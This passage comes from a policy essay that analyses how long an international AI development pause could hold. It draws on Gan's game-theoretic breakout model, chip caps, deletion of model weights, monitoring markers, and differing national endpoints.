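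The last date at which the agreement is supportable is sensitive to the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start, while halving it keeps the agreement supportable until month 31.8, when so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a violator could catch up. If restarting takes two months instead of none, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. With the prepared governments' response time of three and a half months, it would be about month 5 or 6, and with a seven-month response there could be no agreement.

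The countries could also extend the agreement by verifying that both were doing the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that the pause could then remain supportable until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

### Deterrence with a 68% chance of success

At the point where cheating stops being worthwhile, a follower that broke the agreement anyway would still have an e^(−0.383), or 68%, chance of escaping detection and succeeding. Gan's condition deters a government whose view of the odds and payoffs matches the model, since a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out at 2.5. It offers little protection against a government that misjudges its chances or wants control more than Gan assumes.

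To hold the chance of success to 10%, states would need *mw* to be at least ln(10), or 2.303, which would take six times as much monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Findings per month to deter a breakout | Findings per month to hold success to 10% | Cost to each country of the 10% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0319 | 0.192 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 0.0445 | 0.267 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 0.0667 | 0.401 | 10.8 |

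Each country values the agreement at only 1.5 more than a race, so neither would pay for the 10% standard at any date. If they spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring at the start, a breakout would still have a 51% chance of success. For the countries to pay for the 10% standard, the cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 per unit to about 7.8 at the start, or to about 3.7 after two years.

Punishment could partly substitute for monitoring. In the model, a violator that is caught returns to the race it would have faced without an agreement and suffers no further penalty. If other states could also impose a penalty worth 1.0 without loss to themselves, the critical window would fall from 6.89 to about 4.4 months, and the agreement would remain supportable until about month 30. This illustrates Iklé's case for punitive measures numerically, although the chance of an undetected breakout would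 be even higher at the new threshold.

### The same agreement with other endpoints

When two countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead. If passing the rival's frontier counts as a successful breakout, the response window is zero from the first day, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating.

Gan therefore measures breakout between equals to a decisive lead of *Δ* months. This is a distance, namely the progress that AI would make in the first *Δ* months of development at full speed. A violator needs *Δ* months to cover it at the start of the pause and less time later, when it has more chips. After *d* months of compliance, the window is

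(1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (e^(*γΔ*) − 1) × e^(−*γd*)],

where *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research speed. Because research speed doubles every year, *γ* is ln(2)/12, or about 0.0578.

If the decisive lead is 12 months and the breakout begins 12 months into the pause, then e^(*γΔ*) is 2, because research speed doubles in 12 months, and e^(−*γd*) is one half. The expression in square brackets is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. Its logarithm is 0.405, and dividing by *γ* gives 7.02 months.

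The table keeps the payoffs and the cost of monitoring fixed. In the rows for equal countries, only the endpoint changes.

| Countries | Endpoint | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Last supportable date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind | Matching the frozen frontier | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months | Month 18.9 |
| Equal | Passing the rival's frontier | None | None | None | Never |
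| Equal | A 6-month lead | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months | Never |
| Equal | A 9-month lead | 9.0 months | 5.08 months | 2.72 months | Month 5.7 |
| Equal | A 12-month lead | 12.0 months | 7.02 months | 3.86 months | Month 12.4 |
| Equal | An 18-month lead | 18.0 months | 11.24 months | 6.52 months | Month 22.8 |

If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement is never possible, because the response window is shorter than the required 6.89 months even on the first day. If a lead must be 18 months to be decisive, long enough to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, an agreement is possible for almost two years. Whether equal rivals could have an agreement at all therefore depends on how long a decisive lead is, and Gan offers no evidence about that.

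The leader might also be the one to cheat. In the main example, the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, however long the pause has lasted. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Breakout could also be measured to the first AI that outperforms the best experts. By that measure, the follower's breakout in the main example would not be decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier after a year, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of AI. The leader restarts in month 36 with 64 times its original computing power and builds AI that outperforms the best experts in month 39.6, before the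 follower does.

The main result therefore depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. The follower would have the best AI in the world for about two years before the leader passed it again. The date of month 18.9 matters if the follower could use that time to disable the leader's data centres or gain a lasting military advantage. But if the only thing that counts is who finishes first, the leader could miss the breakout entirely without losing.

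### Testing the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the invented payoffs for survival and control, and small changes to them have large effects. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the critical window rises to about 8.6 months and the agreement lasts only until about month 12. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date at which the agreement is supportable falls to month 2.9.

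The assumed risks of catastrophe matter just as much. The game sets the chance of catastrophe at 40% for a race and 10% for a pause, but in the same paper's simulations the chances are 80% and 2.3%. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart a race this dangerous. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where an unrestrained race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days.

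Many of the other inputs come from the scenario in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project offered some of the scenario's numbers only "for the sake of example", including an 18-month period of rapid progress and a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. When Gan doubles the period of rapid progress to 36 months, the last supportable date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The strength of the follower matters much more. Gan's fitted follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed, which under Gan's square-root rule takes 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China probably has more than that. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario gives the United States 80% of the world's computing power before its agreement and China 8%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do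 its own research at about 32% of the leader's speed. Gan tested followers at 27%, where the agreement lasted until month 8.0, and at 42%, where it lasted until month 2.5. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

The model also assumes that a country complying with the pause absorbs nothing from its rival. In practice, a follower might legally collect published methods and the outputs of the leader's models for a year, then use them on the first day of a breakout. Forethought raises this problem for *AI 2040*, in which companies publish new algorithms and regulators ban the dangerous ones. If a year of collecting helped as much as a year of diffusion, the constant-speed formula would give a catch-up time of about 4.4 months instead of 12, even with no additional chips.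 That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a state can't fully absorb a method without using it.

In the game, every finding is true and public, and the leader acts on it without argument. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was very different. A false alarm would also be harmful, because the leader responds to a finding by restarting the race. Gan acknowledges that false or private findings would need a richer model. The game also covers only one decision at a time, and countries that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly might cooperate more readily.

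*Agreements Have a Clock* has a single author, Gan, and nobody appears to have published a reply to it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked the output personally. The central formulas are short enough to verify by hand, and they give the stated results.

Forethought makes the same basic argument without a formal model. It calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" and reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power would make a period of runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same increase makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so if the AI Futures Project estimate is right, the window shrinks faster than Gan calculates. The direction of the effect therefore seems well founded, but month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast.

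### Capping the chips as well

The response window shrinks in Gan's model because computing power grows regardless of the agreement, but states could agree to stop that growth. If the follower's stock of chips were fixed from the day the pause began, Gan's fitted values imply that it would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it cheated immediately or two years later. The window would never fall to 6.89 months. Even between equal countries, the progress that makes up a six-month lead would take 7.2 months on a fixed stock of chips, which could be just long enough to support an agreement.

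*AI 2040* takes a middle course, in which the two countries choose how fast computing power grows through the joint control of new chips that Astral Codex Ten describes. Forethought quotes growth of about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan assumes fourfold. At the slower rates, the constant-speed formula implies that the catch-up time would take roughly three to eight years to fall from 12 months to the critical 6.89, compared with about a year and a half at Gan's rate. The plan's pause lasts five years, so it may or may not outlast the window. China would also start closer to the United States than Gan's follower does, because the plan makes AI research public and lets China increase its share of the world's chips.

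The scenario's designers accept this growth because they think the alternatives are worse. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of them, argues that AI should continue to improve during a slowdown so that it can help with safety research. Extra chips are harder to leak than better algorithms, and they let companies use safer methods that need more computation. But the post warns that if the agreement collapses, the same chips could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. It cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that such an agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

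Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a cheating rival's data centres, as the plan requires, because the government would lose its own too and the rival might already have copied its new model elsewhere. In Gan's terms, the response is credible only if the government prefers it to waiting, which would be much less likely once the economy depended on those data centres. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and factories at first and improving AI slowly through software. States could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built.

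A cap could also distinguish between kinds of chip. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips that can only run existing ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under this plan, companies could serve more customers without adding to the chips available for a forbidden training run. Inference-only chips would still help a violator, which could use them to run automated researchers and keep its older chips for training and experiments.

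Under a complete freeze on chips, better methods could still reduce the computation a violator needs. As a rough guide, suppose an efficiency gain has the same effect as an equal increase in computing power. If methods improved threefold a year, the window would shrink to 6.89 months after about 21 months under the constant-speed formula, only four months later than with Gan's growth in chips. If a research ban held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the window would take nearly five years to shrink that far.

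## Choosing an endpoint and a safety margin

The September 2026 essay that proposes adapting the Iran deal to AI would have states first name the AI that nobody may build, then estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to build it from the best AI the agreement permits. If that time was too short, they would permit only less capable AI. An agreement could therefore forbid a harmless model because a violator could build a dangerous one from it too quickly.

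The essay measures breakout to the point where AI can improve itself with full autonomy or enable biological attacks, for example by helping someone create and release a new deadly virus. It aims for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the writer can be confident the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow-moving institutions time to react. The writer admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary. The difference between the estimate and this one-year minimum is the safety margin, which the writer includes because they would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

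If the actual breakout time were one year, states that needed seven months to respond would have five months to find the violation, and states that needed four months would have eight.

This endpoint covers both full self-improvement and biological weapons, so the time to respond depends on whichever capability comes first. The essay puts full self-improvement one to two years away at the current pace, but gives no figure for biological weapons. Anthropic's hesitant judgement of Mythos 5 suggests that permitted models may already be close to that capability. If they are, an agreement could meet its target for self-improvement but leave other states far less time to respond to a biological weapons capability.

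### Can anyone estimate the time?

A three-year estimate protects the one-year floor unless the violator moves more than three times as fast as expected. A two-year estimate allows only a twofold error, and a sustained doubling in the pace of research, which Anthropic watches for, would use all of it. Errors this large are easy to make. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033, a spread wider than the whole safety margin.

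Companies can predict some things about a large model from small experiments by using scaling laws, which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But MIRI points out that a model's score on text prediction means little until someone connects it to real abilities, and that scaling laws assume fixed training methods and data. MIRI thinks people might be able to make solid predictions if a halt stopped progress in both. Predictions would then be least reliable at the start of an agreement, when negotiators need them to set the limit, which favours starting with a strict limit and relaxing it later.

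Nobody could thoroughly test an AI breakout estimate either. The United States reportedly ran centrifuges of the same type as Iran's to check its assumptions, but a trial AI breakout would have to stop before it succeeded, because success would create the forbidden system. A test team could measure its early rate of progress, but the acceleration that matters most would come later.

Someone would also need the authority to produce the estimate. In MIRI's draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body would update the thresholds, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have the power to modify the agreement. Each member would have a reason to report a long breakout time for itself and a short one for its rival.

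An independent council might be more even-handed, but governments could reject its findings. Finke discusses such a council for the related task of deciding when to relax an agreement. A government might worry more about unemployment than the council did, worry less about AI escaping human control, or be more willing to take risks. Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition an agreement sets, whether or not that serves its purpose. A company that would lose its best model if the estimate fell below two years would have a strong incentive to argue for a longer estimate.

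Finke instead suggests asking experts narrower questions that the governments consider central. For breakout, experts could report how many chips a state could bring together within a month, or how much the compute needed for a given model had fallen over the past year. Inspectors could check such answers more easily, but governments would still have to judge how much compute a dangerous system needs. Finke describes a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, because it is harder to agree on whether someone has met a condition when that condition is closer to the real risk.

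### Deleting models to gain time

By its own figures, the essay's target was already out of reach when it was published, because AI was too advanced. The writer thinks states should probably destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. A violator would then have to start from a weaker model, but no weaker than the best open-weight models, which anyone can keep. The essay estimates that these are six to eight months behind the frontier.

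Adding that lag to the one or two years gives a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months at the current pace. So even if companies deleted every closed model more capable than the open ones, states might miss the two-year target and would not reach three years. The gain from deletion could also be smaller than six to eight months. Engineers would still know how they trained the deleted models, and with 100,000 chips they could repeat a run as large as Grok 4's in less than five months.

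States would have to gain the rest of the time by restricting chips, which the essay also recommends. Under the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, doubling breakout time from 18 months to three years would require cutting a violator's computing power to a quarter. If states deleted no models, they would have to lengthen breakout time from one year to three, which would require cutting computing power to a ninth.

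Inspectors could watch a company erase a model but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy, since a model of a few terabytes fits on a portable drive. The sacrifice would also be unequal, because the United States would give up its best models while a country whose models were no better than the open ones would give up nothing. Finke expects states to accept more intrusion when they believe strongly in the danger, as they did when they let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants, though those inspections did not require the leading powers to destroy their best weapons.

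The essay also proposes letting the authority that runs the pause lower the limit later. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete the most capable permitted model and go back to its predecessor. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, nobody could take it back, so the authority would reduce the number of chips that any party could hold.

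These adjustments could restore breakout time, but they could also give a state that is behind a reason to leak a method, because the leader would then have to delete its best model. A government that can't predict which models it will lose next year also has more reason to leave the agreement. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

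Stricter limits are also harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. Their draft starts at 16 H100s, so to keep the same assurance it would have to cover clusters of about five H100s after one year and about two after two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the task most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Faster chips and better ways to train over slow connections make detection harder still, because they let a violator use smaller buildings or scattered consumer hardware. Lowering the limit may therefore lengthen the detection delay as well as the breakout time.

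### One violator, six breakout times

If a state turned 100,000 H100-equivalents to forbidden training, it would pass MIRI's cap in 7 hours and match the old frontier in 145 days, as calculated earlier. The later times are assumptions. Reaching a named capability that no model has yet would take a training run twice as long as matching the old frontier, or 290 days. The state would automate AI research after 12 months and gain a decisive strategic advantage after 30 months.

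The last four columns give the detection window in months. The first three assume that other states need four, two and seven months to respond, respectively. The fourth also assumes four months, but with every breakout three times as fast.

| Endpoint | Breakout time | 4-month response | 2-month response | 7-month response | Breakout 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named capability the violator already has | 0 | None | None | None | None |
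| Passing the compute cap | 7 hours | None | None | None | None |
| Matching the frozen frontier | 4.8 months | 0.8 | 2.8 | None | None |
| A named capability that needs a new run | 9.5 months | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Automated AI research | 12 months | 8 | 10 | 5 | None |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 30 months | 26 | 28 | 23 | 6 |

The same monitoring can look much better or worse depending on the endpoint. Suppose monitors have the same chance of discovering a violation each month and take six months on average to find it. If the response takes four months, the chance of finding the violation in time is 12% when the endpoint is the frozen frontier, 60% for the new capability, 74% for automated research and 99% for a decisive advantage. An official could truthfully quote any of these figures as the chance of catching the violator in time.

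Speed matters almost as much. In the final column, states have no time to protect any endpoint except a decisive advantage, and the two training runs could shorten that much within a year if methods improved at the 3x rate that MIRI uses. At that rate, the runs would take 16 and 32 days two years into a pause, which is too short even for states that could respond in two months.

A slower start would help the other states. If the violator first spent two months removing monitors and connecting chips, and this counted as part of the violation, every window would grow by two months except the one for a capability the violator already had. With a four-month response, the compute cap would still have no window.

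Cutting the response time is the change the other states can control most. Cutting it from four months to two would more than triple the window for the frozen frontier.

### The last point of effective response

If breakout is measured to a decisive strategic advantage, other states have more than two years to find the violation only if a response that takes effect in month 30 still works. The last point of effective response is the latest moment when other states can start a response and still prevent what they fear. It depends on which responses they are able and willing to use.

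Each available response must start by a certain date, which is the date it stops working, or the date of the feared event if that comes first, minus its response time. The last point at which other states can still respond is the latest of these start dates.

Suppose the other states are prepared to sabotage the violator's data centres but not to bomb them. Sabotage takes four months and stops working in month 15, because by then the violator's automated researchers have secured its networks. The latest the other states can start is therefore month 11, which is before the violator automates its research and 19 months before it gains a decisive advantage. The monitors in the example now have an 84% chance of catching the violator in time, down from 99%, although its breakout time is still 30 months.

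Other states might have much longer to respond if they were willing to bomb the data centres. The last point at which they can respond is therefore partly a political judgement, and a government can make it earlier by ruling out a response. A violator that expects its rivals not to use force can plan on the earlier date.

The last point can come early for technical reasons too. MIRI warns that once someone has trained a dangerous AI, it may be impossible to contain. Scher and colleagues conclude that if an existing model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, or can do a large share of AI research, states have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require more invasive monitoring than their draft provides. In an agreement designed only to stop training, the last point therefore comes some time before the training run ends, even if the harm comes years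 later.

For some dangers, the last point comes after the endpoint. The table gives no window for a capability that the violator already has, but other states can still reduce the harm by repairing their networks or distributing protective equipment.

A safety margin should therefore protect the last point at which a response can still work, not just the endpoint. If the only available response stops working four months before the AI can fully improve itself, the essay's one-year floor leaves eight months to find the violation and respond. States that need four months to respond then have four months to find it, half of the eight they would have if the response worked right up to the endpoint.

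The last point would be hard to date exactly, because the other states would have to estimate when a secretive government would have made its networks too secure to attack or finished copying its models to other sites. They could easily be wrong by several months, so they would need to plan for an earlier date than their best estimate.

### Using several markers

An agreement can use several markers, which are observable events that trigger a prepared step. Early markers would justify inspections and later ones stronger action. MIRI's draft has two, its compute thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An unapproved run just above the lower threshold is probably harmless, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

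This gap between the thresholds gives a lot of warning about small clusters and hardly any about large ones. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to get from the first threshold to the second, but 100,000 chips would need seven hours. For large data centres, the useful early markers come before training. They include missing chips, broken monitoring equipment and a refusal to admit inspectors.

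MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests that the United States and China could inspect particular sites on suspicion, looking for a training run spread across many locations. A violator could disguise the traffic between the sites, but inspectors who found one might find evidence of the rest. Such a suspicion would be enough to justify an inspection, though it would be a weak basis for sanctions.

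If inspectors confirmed an undeclared run, or a state refused to let them in, other states could stop chip deliveries and impose sanctions. Evidence that the violator was automating its research might justify disabling its data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a similar escalation, from diplomacy and economic sanctions to direct disruption.

Early markers save time even when they don't stop the violation. Suppose the four-month response consists of one month to confirm the finding, one to decide and two to act. If an early marker has already led governments to complete the first two steps, they need only two months once the stronger evidence arrives, so they can wait two months longer for it.

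Waiting for several markers also reduces false alarms, but it raises the risk of missing a real violation. Suppose monitors watch 1,000 data centres, and one of them begins a violation every ten years. Each marker appears at 90% of violating sites, and at 2% of innocent sites in any given year. The table assumes that the markers are independent.

| Markers required before acting | False alarms per decade | Real violations found per decade | Chance that an alarm is real |
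|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 0.90 | Less than 1% |
| Two | 4 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Three | 0.08 | 0.73 | 90% |

States should inspect after one marker but require three before using force, because twenty unnecessary inspections a year would be a nuisance, while twenty attacks on innocent data centres could start a war. Real markers would occur together more often than the table implies, which would make three of them weaker evidence. For example, a company hiding a commercial secret might restrict inspectors, obscure its power use and refuse to explain its work all at once.

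The third marker may also appear too late. In the sabotage example, states had to start by month 11, so a sign of automated research in month 12 would confirm their suspicions after their last chance to respond effectively. States can reduce this problem by taking reversible measures on weaker evidence. Delaying the renewal of a data centre's operating licence by a week does much less damage than destroying the data centre, and the operator can resume work if inspectors find nothing.

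States might also see a marker before they had a response ready. *How to Catch a GPU* does not settle what should trigger a response to a detected violation, how states should resolve disputes, or who would operate the system. If negotiators left these questions open, states would have to negotiate them after the first alarm, while the chips could keep running. If a state passed a marker without consequences, others would have less reason to take the next one seriously.

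Publishing a series of markers also lets a violator know what to expect. After the first inspection it may stop hiding and put every chip it has into finishing quickly, so the early steps should include measures that limit its computing power. If other states respond with a warning and then six months of talks, the violator might just hurry.

### Parties that fear different endpoints

States could agree on a pause and still disagree about whether it left enough time. Scher and colleagues observe that people may support a halt even if they are not worried about AI escaping human control. Finke lists other reasons to limit AI, including engineered pandemics, unemployment and military AI that weakens deterrence, and argues that the parties need to agree on both the limit and their reasons for it.

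Two governments watching the violator in the table could have different deadlines for responding. The first fears foreign domination, which would come in month 30. It plans to respond by restarting its own AI development, which takes 12 months to have an effect, so it must start by month 18. The second fears losing control of self-improving AI, which it expects to happen in month 12. Another AI race would make that danger worse, so its only useful response is to stop the violator's chips. That takes four months, so it must start by month 8.

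If monitors find the violation in month 13, the first government has five months left to respond, but the second is already five months too late. The first government's response may alarm the second as much as the violation did. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

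A government mainly concerned about jobs would probably measure to the frozen frontier instead. If the response takes four months, the table shows a margin of less than a month for that endpoint, though the first government would consider the agreement quite safe.

The parties may also disagree because they have different amounts of computing power. A state with a million chips could do the 290-day run in 29 days if it kept them equally busy. The same rules would therefore give states different breakout times. A uniform two-year target would require stricter limits on the country with more chips, currently the United States, and its negotiators would probably call that unfair.

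One solution is to adopt the limit that the most worried party needs. That party's deadline for responding would come first, so the others would have time to spare. But the others would give up more of AI's benefits than they thought necessary. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, which could make up for part of that loss. The parties could also agree on how to respond to each observable violation without agreeing on which danger justifies the response.

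### The case for one number

A single low compute cap would avoid many of these arguments. Developers would be less likely to cross it by accident than they would a capability limit, and inspectors could check it without judging what the model will be good at. Governments would need to prepare for only one kind of accusation, and a violator would have fewer definitions to dispute while its chips kept running.

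A low enough cap also lets states cooperate without agreeing on what they fear. A government worried about unemployment and one worried about superintelligence can both accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP if each believes the danger it fears begins above that level. If states used several markers instead, they would have to negotiate each one, and a reluctant party could delay agreement on any of them.

The compute cap would still have to be set at the right level. MIRI admits that its cap is a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the agreement. A lower cap would reduce that risk but be harder to enforce because, as MIRI points out, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. Unless a research ban stopped methods from improving, the cap would also have to keep falling, so the standard would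 be simple to state but need regular renegotiation.

A cap also doesn't show how much time is left after someone exceeds it. It is probably best to define a violation with one number and use separate breakout estimates to decide how low that number should be and how quickly states must be able to respond. Each government could estimate the time to the endpoint it feared. If inspectors confirmed the forbidden run in its first week, both governments in the example would have more than seven months before their last points, and neither would have to convince the other about which danger came first.
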